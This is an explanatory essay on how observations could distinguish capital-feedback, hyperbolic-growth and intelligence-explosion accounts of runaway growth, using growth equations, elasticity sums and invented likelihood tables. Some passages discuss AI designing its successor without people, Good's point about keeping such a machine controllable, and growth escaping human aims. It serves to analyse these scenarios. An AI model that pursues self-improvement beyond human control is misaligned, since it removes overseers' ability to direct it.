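# How to tell capital-feedback, hyperbolic-growth and intelligence-explosion accounts apart by what can be observed

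## Three accounts of runaway growth and the loop behind each

Runaway growth speeds itself up, because the larger a thing becomes, the faster it grows. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have described different ways this could happen to the world economy or to artificial intelligence. In the capital-feedback account, capital (machines, buildings, software and the money that buys them) drives its own expansion through reinvested returns, and depends less and less on human labor and human aims. In the hyperbolic-growth account, the growth rate of the world economy rises with its size, because a larger economy produces more ideas. In the intelligence-explosion account, AI that can do AI research speeds up its own improvement enough for progress to keep accelerating.

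The three accounts differ in what grows, what the feedback loop passes through, and what the loop still needs from outside. They should therefore imply different patterns in wages, output and spending on computers, at least sometimes. People often confuse them, understandably, since in each one a feedback loop leads to accelerating growth.

### Growth rates, doubling times and feedback

World output is the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, and its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises from one year to the next. At 3 percent a year, output doubles in about 23 years. At 30 percent, it doubles in about 2.6 years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call growth explosive from roughly 30 percent a year.

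Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time never changes. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as a power of the quantity's current level, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next 50, the next 25, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone working in the field takes the infinity literally. He writes that researchers who use such curves typically expect reality to diverge from the model before the date when the curve reaches infinity. They claim only that the curve fits some important part of the path better than an equally simple alternative would.

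A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs become its later inputs. Some loops damp change, as a thermostat does. Others amplify it, as a savings account does when its interest earns interest. But an account that pays 5 percent keeps growing at 5 percent, so a loop can amplify change without raising the growth rate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that most technologies arguably have feedback loops, and they propose a stricter test. A system shows self-sustaining acceleration if, with all outside inputs held fixed, its growth rate is higher when its level is higher.

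The test is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. Here, it measures how much the yearly additions to a stock rise when the stock itself rises by 1 percent. If additions rise by less than 1 percent, the percentage growth rate falls. If they rise by exactly 1 percent, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If they rise by more, the rate increases. The elasticity of a loop with several steps is the product of the elasticities of its steps, so steps of 0.8 and 1.5 give 1.2, which is enough for accelerating growth. When several loops run side by side, the total is the sum of their products. Because the steps in a loop multiply, one weak step can hold back an otherwise strong loop, and much of the disagreement about runaway growth is about which step is weak.

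### Capital feedback

The capital-feedback account comes from the British philosopher Nick Land. In a March 2014 conference talk, *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence* (Land, 2014), he said that the single question named in the title had guided his interests for twenty years. "Teleological" means having to do with ends, so the thesis is that capitalism and artificial intelligence are one process with one end. In support, he argued that in each generation, people who study self-organizing machines and people who argue for unregulated markets arrive at recognizably the same ideas about spontaneous order, even though the vocabulary changes. The parallel is suggestive, but two subjects can have such ideas in common without sharing a mechanism.

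Land explains the mechanism in his other writing. *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* describes a circuit in which commerce and industry stimulate each other in a runaway process, and names Karl Marx among those who had already seen important parts of it. Land's essay "Teleoplexy", in Mackay and Avanessian's *#ACCELERATE#*, starts the circuit with saving. He follows the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk in describing saving as diverting resources from immediate consumption into improving the equipment people produce with.

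The philosopher Vincent Lê spells out the rest of the loop while interviewing Land, and the wording is his, not Land's. As Lê, in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, has it, the steps run as follows:

1. Producers compete, so each of them has to keep its costs down.
2. To keep costs down, they put most of their profits into better means of production and spend little on their own consumption.
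3. Better means of production bring lower costs and higher profits.
4. The profits go back into the means of production, and market competition sorts the real improvements from the failed ones.

No owner needs to want the overall result. In Land's version, market prices eventually steer capital into automation, self-replication and self-improvement, and finally into an intelligence explosion, while human purposes gradually stop influencing where it goes.

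Land gives no equations. He admits in "Teleoplexy" that accelerationism, the school of thought he writes for, must eventually measure what it describes, but he does not do so in the essay. Anyone who wants numbers has to borrow a formal model from growth economics, which Land did not propose and might well reject.

The natural starting point is a model in which capital feedback fails. In the growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956, output depends on capital and labor together, and people save part of output to build more capital:

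Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

dK/dt = sY − δK

Y is output, K the stock of capital, L the number of workers and A their general productivity. The second line gives the change in capital over time, which is the share s of output that people invest minus the share δ of existing capital that wears out. The exponent α is less than one, which produces Solow's diminishing returns. If α is 0.3, doubling the number of machines for the same workers raises output by only 23 percent.

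In an invented example, investment adds 8 percent to the capital stock in the first year while 5 percent wears out, so capital grows by 3 percent. As machines are added for a fixed number of workers, each new machine adds less output than the last, and so less investment, while 5 percent of the stock still wears out each year. Growth slows toward zero, and the stock never doubles. In this model, reinvestment cannot sustain growth without more workers or better technology from outside.

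Now suppose that firms can build workers. Erdil and Besiroglu work through this case with AI systems that do what human workers do. Part of investment buys ordinary capital and part buys AI workers, so that both K and L grow out of reinvested output. The two exponents add up to one, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output. Count the AI workers as one more kind of capital and the formula collapses into the simplest one in growth theory:

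Y = AK

Here A is the output per unit of capital. Capital has no diminishing returns and L drops out of the production function, so the capital stock grows at the rate sA − δ regardless of its size.

The constant growth rate can be very high. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI worker might cost about 15,000 dollars, based on 2023 hardware prices and a common guess at the human brain's computing power. At that price, output would grow by more than 30 percent a year once society saved about a fifth of it, a normal savings rate for a Western country. The estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the software is as efficient as the brain.

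But 30 percent every year is still exponential growth. The elasticity in Y = AK is exactly one, so reinvestment alone raises the growth rate once and then produces no further acceleration. Land writes that in any circuit driven by its own output "acceleration is normal behavior", which is true of absolute growth each year but false of the percentage rate unless something else improves too.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) offers one candidate for that something else. In its model, capital and labor may need each other while the range of automated tasks is fixed. But that range widens as data and capital accumulate, until capital dominates production and labor contributes little. With reinvestment, output then grows without bound in finite time. Earlier models of growth through capital usually assumed that capital easily replaces labor. Here, accumulation brings that about, which is much closer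 in spirit to Land. The model still covers only his claim about labor, not his claim about human aims.

### Hyperbolic growth

The hyperbolic-growth account was originally about human population rather than machines. In Ord's summary, the economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size at the time, and he explained this with a feedback loop.

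More people produce more ideas, since each has some chance of inventing a better plow or a better way to store grain. These ideas raise output. In a poor farming society, the extra output mostly feeds more children instead of making people richer, so the population grows and produces ideas even faster.

This loop is powerful because ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same one at once. A million farmers can use the same plow design, even though two of them can't use the same plow at once. If a society doubles its people, land and tools, it produces twice as much with the ideas it already has. It also has twice as many people to find new ideas, so in time it produces more than twice as much. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

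The equation follows in two short steps. Let the growth rate of technology be proportional to population, and let the food supply keep population in proportion to technology. Population then grows at a percentage rate proportional to its own size. If people stay near subsistence, output follows population, and its percentage growth rate rises with its level as well. The general form, which Erdil and Besiroglu also use, is

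dY/dt = kY^c, with c greater than one

where k is a constant and c measures the returns to scale. The percentage growth rate is k × Y^(c−1), which climbs as Y does. With c equal to two, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, exactly as in the example of 100, 50 and 25 years.

The weak step in this loop is from output to people. At some point as countries grew rich, higher incomes stopped leading to more children, which demographers call the demographic transition. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and growth, argues that faster-than-exponential growth ended with this transition, around 1900. People kept having ideas that raised output, but the extra output no longer led to more people who could have ideas.

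A model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 describes what is left once the loop has come open. New ideas depend on the number of researchers L and on the stock of ideas already found:

dA/dt = q × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant q is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ is at most one because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β is positive because ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, q × L^λ / A^β. With a fixed number of researchers, this rate keeps falling as A grows. To hold it steady, the number of researchers has to keep rising, and in the long run ideas grow at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce.

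The account implies that world economic growth accelerates for as long as a larger economy leads to more producers of ideas, not that it must always accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu think this fits the twentieth century fairly well, since the growth rate of world output stopped rising around the time that population growth slowed in middle- and high-income countries. They acknowledge that the ancient data are poor, and that other economists explain the same history by institutions and give population a smaller role. Anyone who prefers that explanation has no particular reason to expect the loop to close again.

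### The intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the intelligence-explosion argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. *Technological Singularity* reproduces a longer extract, in which Good adds that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In the same extract, he judges it more likely than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

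Good's mistake about the date matters little to his argument. The larger problem is his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. As Ord notes, the argument relies on repetition, with one machine designing a second, the second designing a third, and so on. Good's premises establish that each machine can improve on the last, but not that the improvements stay as large or come any faster. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, the machines keep improving forever but never pass a fixed ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economists' terms, arguing that diminishing returns and bottlenecks could prevent the explosion.

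One equation turns the dispute into a question about a number:

dA/dt = kA^r

A now stands for AI capability, by whatever measure one chooses, and k is again a constant. The exponent r is the elasticity from the stricter test above, so a 1 percent rise in capability raises progress per year by r percent. The percentage growth rate is k × A^(r−1). As capability rises, this rate falls if r is below one, stays constant if r equals one, and rises if r is above one.

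| Exponent | Percentage growth rate | Successive doubling times, if the first takes one year |
|---|---|---|
| r below one (example: 0.5) | falls as capability rises | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 years, and so on |
| r equal to one | constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 years, and so on |
| r above one (example: 1.5) | rises as capability rises | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 years; all doublings fit into about 3.4 years |

Good's scenario requires the conditions in the bottom row. In the top row, each generation of AI still builds a better one and capability still rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Machines could do all AI research while r is below one, so research could be fully automated without an intelligence explosion.

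Research pushes r down by using up its easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples from AI. Researchers have already removed duplicated text from the web pages used to train models and corrected the balance between model size and training data. They can't make either discovery again, and the next gain of the same size takes more effort.

Writers define "intelligence explosion" differently. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, mean a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, which could include a temporary burst. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an intermediate definition, in which the growth rate keeps rising with the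 level of technology while outside inputs stay fixed. This excludes a temporary burst and is close to the intelligence-explosion account as defined at the outset.

The symbol r also has more than one meaning. Chan and colleagues use it for "returns to research effort", which is not necessarily the exponent in the equation above, although acceleration begins at r = 1 under either definition. Two estimates of r can therefore both imply that progress would accelerate, yet differ in size only because they measure different things.

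The power law is a modeling choice. Ord points out that if dA/dt equals A × log(A), A grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. He adds that each cycle of a real feedback loop takes time, and that this generation time limits how explosive the growth can be.

### Where the accounts overlap

In the hyperbolic-growth account, people matter because they have ideas. If machines can have ideas too, they can take people's place in the loop. The loop then no longer needs higher output to lead to more people, a link that broke in the demographic transition.

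Ord shows how this works with Jones's equation, following a model by Davidson and colleagues. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that the amount of AI research labor is the available computing power C multiplied by A. Put C × A in place of L, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = q × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, this is the intelligence-explosion equation with r equal to 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates whenever λ is larger than β, meaning that the gain from extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. When researchers were human, a better idea had to raise output and food production, which supported larger families, before it led to more researchers. With AI, a more efficient program lets more researchers run on the same chips. Ord notes that this models an explosion in the quantity of research labor, without any increase in the researchers' intelligence.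 He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on its own intelligence.

The same replacement could bring back hyperbolic growth in the whole economy. Once AI does the work of people, investment can increase every input to production, including research effort. In the symbols used above, Erdil and Besiroglu find increasing returns whenever α + λ/β is greater than one, where α is now capital's exponent in an economy without human workers. They use an estimate of about 0.32 for λ/β in the United States economy, so α has to exceed 0.68. If doubling all the machines doubles output, α is one, well above that threshold. The result depends on AI replacing human labor across most or all tasks, and a skeptic would dispute that premise before the algebra.

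Capital feedback overlaps with the other two accounts because AI is a form of capital. Firms invest in chips and data centers and expect a return. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback in their richer models, where higher output pays for more computing power and data, which may relieve the bottlenecks on AI research. Land's circuit also ends in an intelligence explosion, so he could take evidence of one as confirmation of his account.

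The three accounts differ in what has to grow. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone could in principle run on a fixed stock of chips, with no growth in the wider economy. Capital feedback needs a growing stock of capital, because that growth is the loop. Hyperbolic growth needs more people or more machines that think, and at least one of the two must increase.

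## When an observation favors one account over another

The same equation, dX/dt = kX^c, can describe the growth of capital, world output or AI capability, so data that fit it are only weak evidence about what is causing the growth.

Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes a good example from David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Roodman's model has one variable, world output, which is projected to reach infinity at a finite date. He doesn't expect infinite output, but he does think some sort of economic explosion will happen again if the patterns of history continue, most plausibly through AI. He may be right, but AI isn't in the equation, so the fit of the curve can't support the claim about AI.

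An AI company's progress may also accelerate without any feedback, simply because investors put ever more money into it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) separates the two cases with a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for infections. This number is the extra research productivity that results from an improvement in AI, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above one, and dies away if it is below one. In Burtsev's basic model, more money or more researchers increase both quantities in the same proportion, so the ratio doesn't change. Progress can therefore be fast even when the ratio is below one. When it is just above one, amplification starts so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress. Burtsev concludes that researchers have to estimate both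 quantities over several development cycles, because they can't get either from the slope of a benchmark chart.

A real feedback loop can produce cycles in innovation, and someone who sees only a recovery could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) describes an economy in which a large stock of knowledge makes new ideas so hard to find that innovation falls sharply. Knowledge then declines, ideas become easier to find, and innovation recovers.

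### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one account over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first account is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying someone's prior odds on the two accounts by this ratio gives the odds they should hold after the observation, so a ratio near one barely changes them.

All the probabilities in this table are invented. They compare the intelligence-explosion account with the capital-feedback account for someone who initially gives each a 50 percent chance.

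| Observation | Probability under intelligence explosion | Probability under capital feedback | Likelihood ratio | Belief in intelligence explosion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center spending doubles in a year | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 47 percent |
| AI progress accelerates for two years on a fixed stock of chips | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 94 percent |
| AI progress fails to accelerate for two years on a fixed stock of chips | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 42 percent |

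A doubling of data-center spending only slightly favors capital feedback over an intelligence explosion, because both accounts predict it. Under capital feedback, firms reinvest their profits in machines that promise a return. Under an intelligence explosion, AI companies want more chips for research. Five such doublings would nearly double the odds in favor of capital feedback if they were independent evidence, but a boom one year makes a boom the next year more likely under either account, so together they shift the odds by less. Overexcited investors could also produce the doubling even if neither account were true.

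Acceleration on a fixed stock of chips would favor the intelligence-explosion account over capital feedback. It is fairly unlikely in any given two years even under the intelligence-explosion account, but it is far more unlikely under capital feedback, and only the comparison matters. If it is also improbable under the hyperbolic-growth account, it is a signature, meaning an observation clearly more probable under one account than under the others. Not seeing it within two years is much weaker evidence, because the intelligence-explosion account already made it unlikely to appear that soon.

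The probability of an observation under each account is hard to estimate. Anyone who estimates it for Land's account is partly guessing what he would predict. If an account is vague enough, its supporters can also claim afterwards that they expected whatever happened. Writing down the probabilities before looking at the data helps.

### Adding the loops together

The accounts' feedback loops can run at the same time, although the table treats the accounts as rivals. In their review of the economics of AI that can do essentially all work, Trammell and Korinek distinguish machines that replicate themselves from machines that improve themselves. They find that fully automating production alone would dramatically raise growth and lower the labor share. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it on its own.

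*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of feedback in one model. Discoveries in one field of research help other fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors automated, the model reaches a singularity within six years. It isn't obvious which account that outcome would support.

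Cunningham and colleagues build on this work for AI. Acceleration sustains itself, in their model, when

ab/(1−h) + yt + aym/(1−h) > 1

All the letters are elasticities, or sums of them:

- a is the response of AI capabilities to algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability.
- b is the response of the pace of algorithmic improvement to AI capabilities.
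- h is the response of that pace to the efficiency already reached. The formula assumes that h is below one.
- y is the response of output to AI capabilities.
- t adds together the responses of capabilities to training compute and to data.
- m adds together the responses of the pace of algorithmic improvement to compute for experiments and to compute for running AI researchers.

The first term, ab/(1−h), represents the AI research loop, which is the feedback in the intelligence-explosion account. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Dividing by 1−h turns an effect on the pace of improvement into its eventual effect on the level of efficiency. If ideas quickly get harder to find, h is low, so 1−h is large and the loop is weak.

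The term yt represents a training loop. More capable AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more training compute and data, which make AI more capable. The loop doesn't require anyone to discover a better algorithm, so it comes close to pure capital feedback.

The remaining term, aym/(1−h), is a research-funding loop. Higher output funds chips to run experiments and AI researchers, which then find better algorithms. Supporters of capital feedback can claim this loop because it works through reinvestment, and supporters of hyperbolic growth can claim it because a larger economy is producing more ideas, with chips in place of people.

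Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 1, b is 0.3, h is 0.5, y is 0.2, t is 1.5 and m is 0.5. The research loop then contributes 0.6, the training loop 0.3 and the research-funding loop 0.2. The total is 1.1, which is above one, so progress accelerates. Removing any one of the loops would bring the total below one, and progress would no longer accelerate.

The useful question is which term is largest and how close the total is to one. In this example, the research loop makes up more than half the total, so in that sense the intelligence-explosion account could reasonably be called mostly right. The research-funding loop still matters, because the acceleration would end without it.

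If AI adds nothing to output, y is zero and both economic loops disappear. But "output" here can mean either an economy's output or a single AI company's revenue. A company can use its revenue to buy chips, and use the chips to build better AI, long before any effect appears in national statistics. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening, although in their rough calibration the research loop is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

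### What the sum leaves out

Cunningham and colleagues hold the number of human researchers fixed, so their formula leaves out the loop through population. In the version of the *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* model closest to Jones's, population growth ultimately drives long-run growth, while saving and research intensity mostly determine the level of output. The omission probably has little effect on forecasts for the next decade, because children take a long time to become researchers. Applied to the last thousand years, however, a formula without population would leave out the main cause that Kremer proposed.

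The economic terms assume that yearly additions to data and to each kind of compute rise in proportion to output. A shortage of electricity or chip factories would break that assumption. Cunningham and colleagues also leave hardware research to later work, so the formula has no loop in which AI designs better chips.

The elasticities can also change. Suppose that training a model takes two steps, each requiring 50 units of compute, and AI cuts one of them to 0.5 units. Total compute falls from 100 to 50.5, so efficiency less than doubles, and further work on the reduced step gains almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. During the spurt, the elasticities could total more than one, but measuring them then would be of little help in predicting what comes next.

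Two further omissions could cause opposite errors. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects that standard growth models assume each doubling of researchers speeds up research by the same proportion, however many there already are. In practice, people have to divide research into useful tasks and combine the results. The article still predicts that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. Burtsev shows that improvements passing between AI companies can make the whole industry self-amplifying even if no single company is. Measuring each company separately could therefore miss this acceleration.

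The formula does not include human aims, so we could not infer from a total far above one whether people still control what the growth is for.

### Holding one input fixed

The definition of self-sustaining acceleration suggests an experiment. Freeze one input, let everything else continue, and see whether progress still speeds up.

If AI companies kept the same chips for several years and progress kept accelerating, purchases of new chips couldn't be the cause. That would strongly favor the intelligence-explosion account. If researchers gave up AI assistance and progress accelerated just as much, the AI research loop would be contributing little. And if progress accelerated while the number of human researchers stayed constant, a growing supply of human minds couldn't explain it, which would count against the older, population-driven form of hyperbolic growth.

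A slowdown on fixed chips is harder to interpret, because researchers may need chips to test their ideas. One common formula, with research labor and compute both starting at one, is

pace of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A negative ρ means that both inputs are essential. If ρ is −0.2 and labor grows without limit, the labor term shrinks to zero and the pace approaches 32 times its starting value. *Forethought's Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar figure, roughly thirtyfold, for an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. So a company with fixed chips might see enormous acceleration at first, and then none. Someone who ended the experiment early would wrongly conclude that the acceleration lasts.

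Freezing chips can also interfere with the loop the experiment is meant to isolate. Josephson points out in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the benefits of the most important algorithms may only appear with a large amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capabilities equal T times A or T times T, whichever is smaller, where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Once A passes T, better algorithms add nothing until someone trains with more compute. AI research might then appear useless as soon as compute stops growing, even if it matters a great deal while compute grows.

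No one has run the full experiment, and past data are a poor substitute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labor can replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Part of the problem is that the possible causes of faster progress grew together, so it is hard to tell which were responsible. By the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collect, staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the world's AI chip capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year.

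Natural experiments, in which an outside event changes one input, would be of limited help. For example, an export ban might cut a country's supply of chips, but its companies would probably look for algorithms that need less compute, and they could still copy discoveries made abroad. Investors might also leave. The ban would then have changed several inputs at once.

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate relies on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve both. The ideal experiment would give research teams random amounts of labor and compute. Because this is expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labor in place of human labor. They also suggest an even cheaper option, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the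 researchers, twice the compute, or both, though managers may guess badly. Even a perfect experiment lasting a few months would measure the elasticities only for that period, leaving open whether they hold as the easy improvements run out.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Much of the disagreement about this evidence comes from different uses of the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Two of the economists behind the summed-loops formula describe these uses in an informal note on the site of METR, an organization that assesses risks from advanced AI. They say everyone agrees that the phrase refers to AI capabilities feeding back into better AI. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use it for any such feedback. Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark, writing for the AI company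 Anthropic, use it only for AI that designs and develops its successor without people. The two economists decided not to use the phrase as a technical term.

A company can meet one definition of recursive self-improvement without meeting the others. If AI writes most of the code but people make the important decisions and progress is steady, the company has recursive self-improvement only in the loosest of the three senses. A company that automated all its research but ran out of good ideas would meet Favaro and Clark's definition even as its progress slowed. Progress can also accelerate with people still involved, since Burtsev notes that the loop can be strong if they check and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently.

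Individual writers also use more than one sense. Cunningham quotes Clark distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies begins to compound. News that a company's engineers work faster with AI is direct evidence for the prosaic version but much weaker evidence for the maximalist one.

### Which predictions are testable

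Some predictions are testable now, meaning that existing data, or data someone could collect at the present pace of progress, would be clearly more probable under one account than another. Predictions about how much a better AI model raises research productivity are an example, even if the companies with the best data haven't published enough to test them.

Other predictions can be tested only if growth accelerates. In 2018, Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The definition is precise, but at 3 percent annual growth output takes about 23 years to double, so nobody can yet say whether a takeoff will happen or which kind it would be.

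The remaining predictions are not testable as stated, usually because they lack a measure or a date. Land's claim that human purposes gradually stop influencing capital lacks both. Another writer can sometimes supply what is missing. The economist William Nordhaus, for example, defined the Singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, a threshold anyone can check. A similar definition would make Land's claim testable, though Land could reasonably object that the resulting prediction is not the one he made.

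## The growth rate of world output

World output is the obvious place to look for runaway growth, because economists publish figures for it every year and have made rough estimates reaching back to prehistory. The three accounts imply different paths for its growth rate, but these paths can stay close together for decades, and for much of that time an ordinary recession changes the growth rate by more than the paths differ.

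### The path each account implies

If the exponent c in the hyperbolic equation dY/dt = kY^c equals 1 + B, the percentage growth rate g is

g = k × Y^B

B is the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to output. When B is 0.5, an economy growing at 3 percent would grow at about 3.015 percent if it were 1 percent larger.

To find when the curve reaches infinity, take Y^(−B), which shrinks toward zero as Y grows. Its rate of change is −B × Y^(−B−1) × dY/dt. Putting in kY^(1+B) for dY/dt leaves −kB, a constant. So Y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero after Y^(−B)/(kB) years, with Y at today's level. Since g is kY^B, this is the same as

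years until infinity = 1 / (B × g)

With growth at 3 percent and B at 0.5, about 67 years remain. The formula also holds at every later date, so fewer than seven years remain once growth reaches 30 percent.

Reinvestment alone gives a constant growth rate. In the model Y = AK, output grows at sA − δ. Suppose a dollar of capital produces a third of a dollar of output a year (A), 5 percent of the capital wears out each year (δ), and people invest 24 percent of output (s). Output then grows by 8 − 5 = 3 percent every year.

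| Years from now | Growth rate, hyperbolic with B = 0.5 | Growth rate, Y = AK | Output, hyperbolic (today = 1) | Output, Y = AK (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 percent | 3.0 percent | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.5 percent | 3.0 percent | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| 30 | 5.5 percent | 3.0 percent | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 12 percent | 3.0 percent | 16 | 4.5 |
| 60 | 30 percent | 3.0 percent | 100 | 6.0 |

Growth in Y = AK can still rise if people invest more, but only up to a ceiling. If they invested all output, s would be one and growth would be A − δ, or about 28 percent in this example. Raising the invested share from 24 to 25.5 percent over ten years would lift growth from 3.0 to 3.5 percent, the same rise as in the hyperbolic column. Telling the two accounts apart over a decade therefore requires figures on investment as well as output.

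If workers remain essential, reinvestment produces slower growth. In the earlier Solow example, where investment adds 8 percent to the capital stock and 5 percent wears out, output grows by only 0.9 percent in the first year if α is 0.3. Growth falls to about 0.5 percent ten years later and about 0.2 percent after thirty years. Land's own account gives no growth rates, so these are only the simplest formal versions of it. *Data-Driven Automation* describes a path where output becomes infinite in finite time, which could look just like a hyperbola.

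In an intelligence explosion, world output can grow at an ordinary rate for a long time and then suddenly accelerate. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), this is because global research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the cognitive labor of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people. AI hardly affects total research effort while its contribution is small, but once it rivals the human contribution, the growth rate of the total jumps.

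As an invented example, suppose human research effort starts at 100 units and grows by 4 percent a year, while AI effort starts at 0.01 units and grows tenfold a year. Total effort then grows by 4.1 percent in the first year, 4.9 in the second, 12 in the third, 77 in the fourth and 417 in the fifth. AI effort roughly equals human effort after four years, but two years before that, an observer of the total would have seen almost no rise in its growth rate.

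AI effort in this example grows tenfold every year regardless of what AI has already achieved, so there is no feedback. A sudden break could therefore appear without an intelligence explosion, because something small and fast-growing had become large. AI research could also accelerate while world output barely responds, because companies need time to turn discoveries into products, and because gains in some tasks may add little to total output while other tasks hold production back.

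How steep the break could be depends on the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. Ord shows that a curve can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero. A cycle might conceivably take days for software, but for the whole economy it includes building factories and power stations, so output would probably stop following the hyperbolic curve well before AI research did.

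### When growth counts as explosive

Tom Davidson's 2021 report on AI and economic growth sets the threshold for explosive growth at about 30 percent a year for world output, roughly ten times the recent rate. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same threshold.

Growth could cross the 30 percent threshold for several reasons. The hyperbolic economy in the table crosses it after 60 years. The Y = AK economy falls just short even if its people consume nothing, but cheap AI workers could raise output per unit of capital and therefore the maximum growth rate, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate. An intelligence explosion might push growth past 30 percent within a few years. A recovery from a catastrophe could also produce a year of 30 percent growth, but that shouldn't count as crossing the threshold.

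The growth rate is also a late indicator. On the hyperbolic path, it reaches 30 percent only after nine-tenths of the time until output supposedly becomes infinite has passed.

### Fitting the curve to history

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to world population. According to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they used 24 estimates from the literature for the years 0 to 1958. In the best fit, the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population (B was close to one in the notation above). The fitted curve reached infinite population on Friday, November 13, 2026.

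Roodman (2020) explains the reasoning behind the equation in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. If two separate populations each grow by 1 percent a year, so does their total, so exponential growth doesn't require people to interact. Growth that speeds up with size does require interaction, such as people copying one another's inventions.

The prediction did well at first. Willms notes that in 1994, halfway between publication and doomsday, population was above the predicted level. It fell below the curve around 2000, according to *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog article on the model. When B is one, population is inversely proportional to the time left before doomsday. That time fell from about 33 years in 1994 to about 7 in 2020, so population should have grown almost fivefold, but it grew by roughly 40 percent.

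Kremer's 1993 study was a more demanding test than the one by von Foerster's group, which had fitted a curve to population by date. Many smooth curves can pass close to a series that rises slowly and then quickly. Kremer tried to use the size of the population to predict its growth between each estimate in his million-year series and the next. He assumed that income per person stayed near subsistence, so he could use population to represent the whole economy. Roodman reports that Kremer, using data up to 1960, estimated B at 1.22 with a standard error of 0.11. Exponential growth would require a B of zero, which is far outside that margin.

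Roodman objects to the way this method handles chance. It adds a separate random error to each interval, as though a shock in one century left the later ones alone. But an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, and everything built on the wheel would then come later too. In his own model, shocks arrive at every instant and alter all later growth. Informally,

growth rate = k × Y^B + δ + random shock

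where δ is a constant that mostly represents depreciation.

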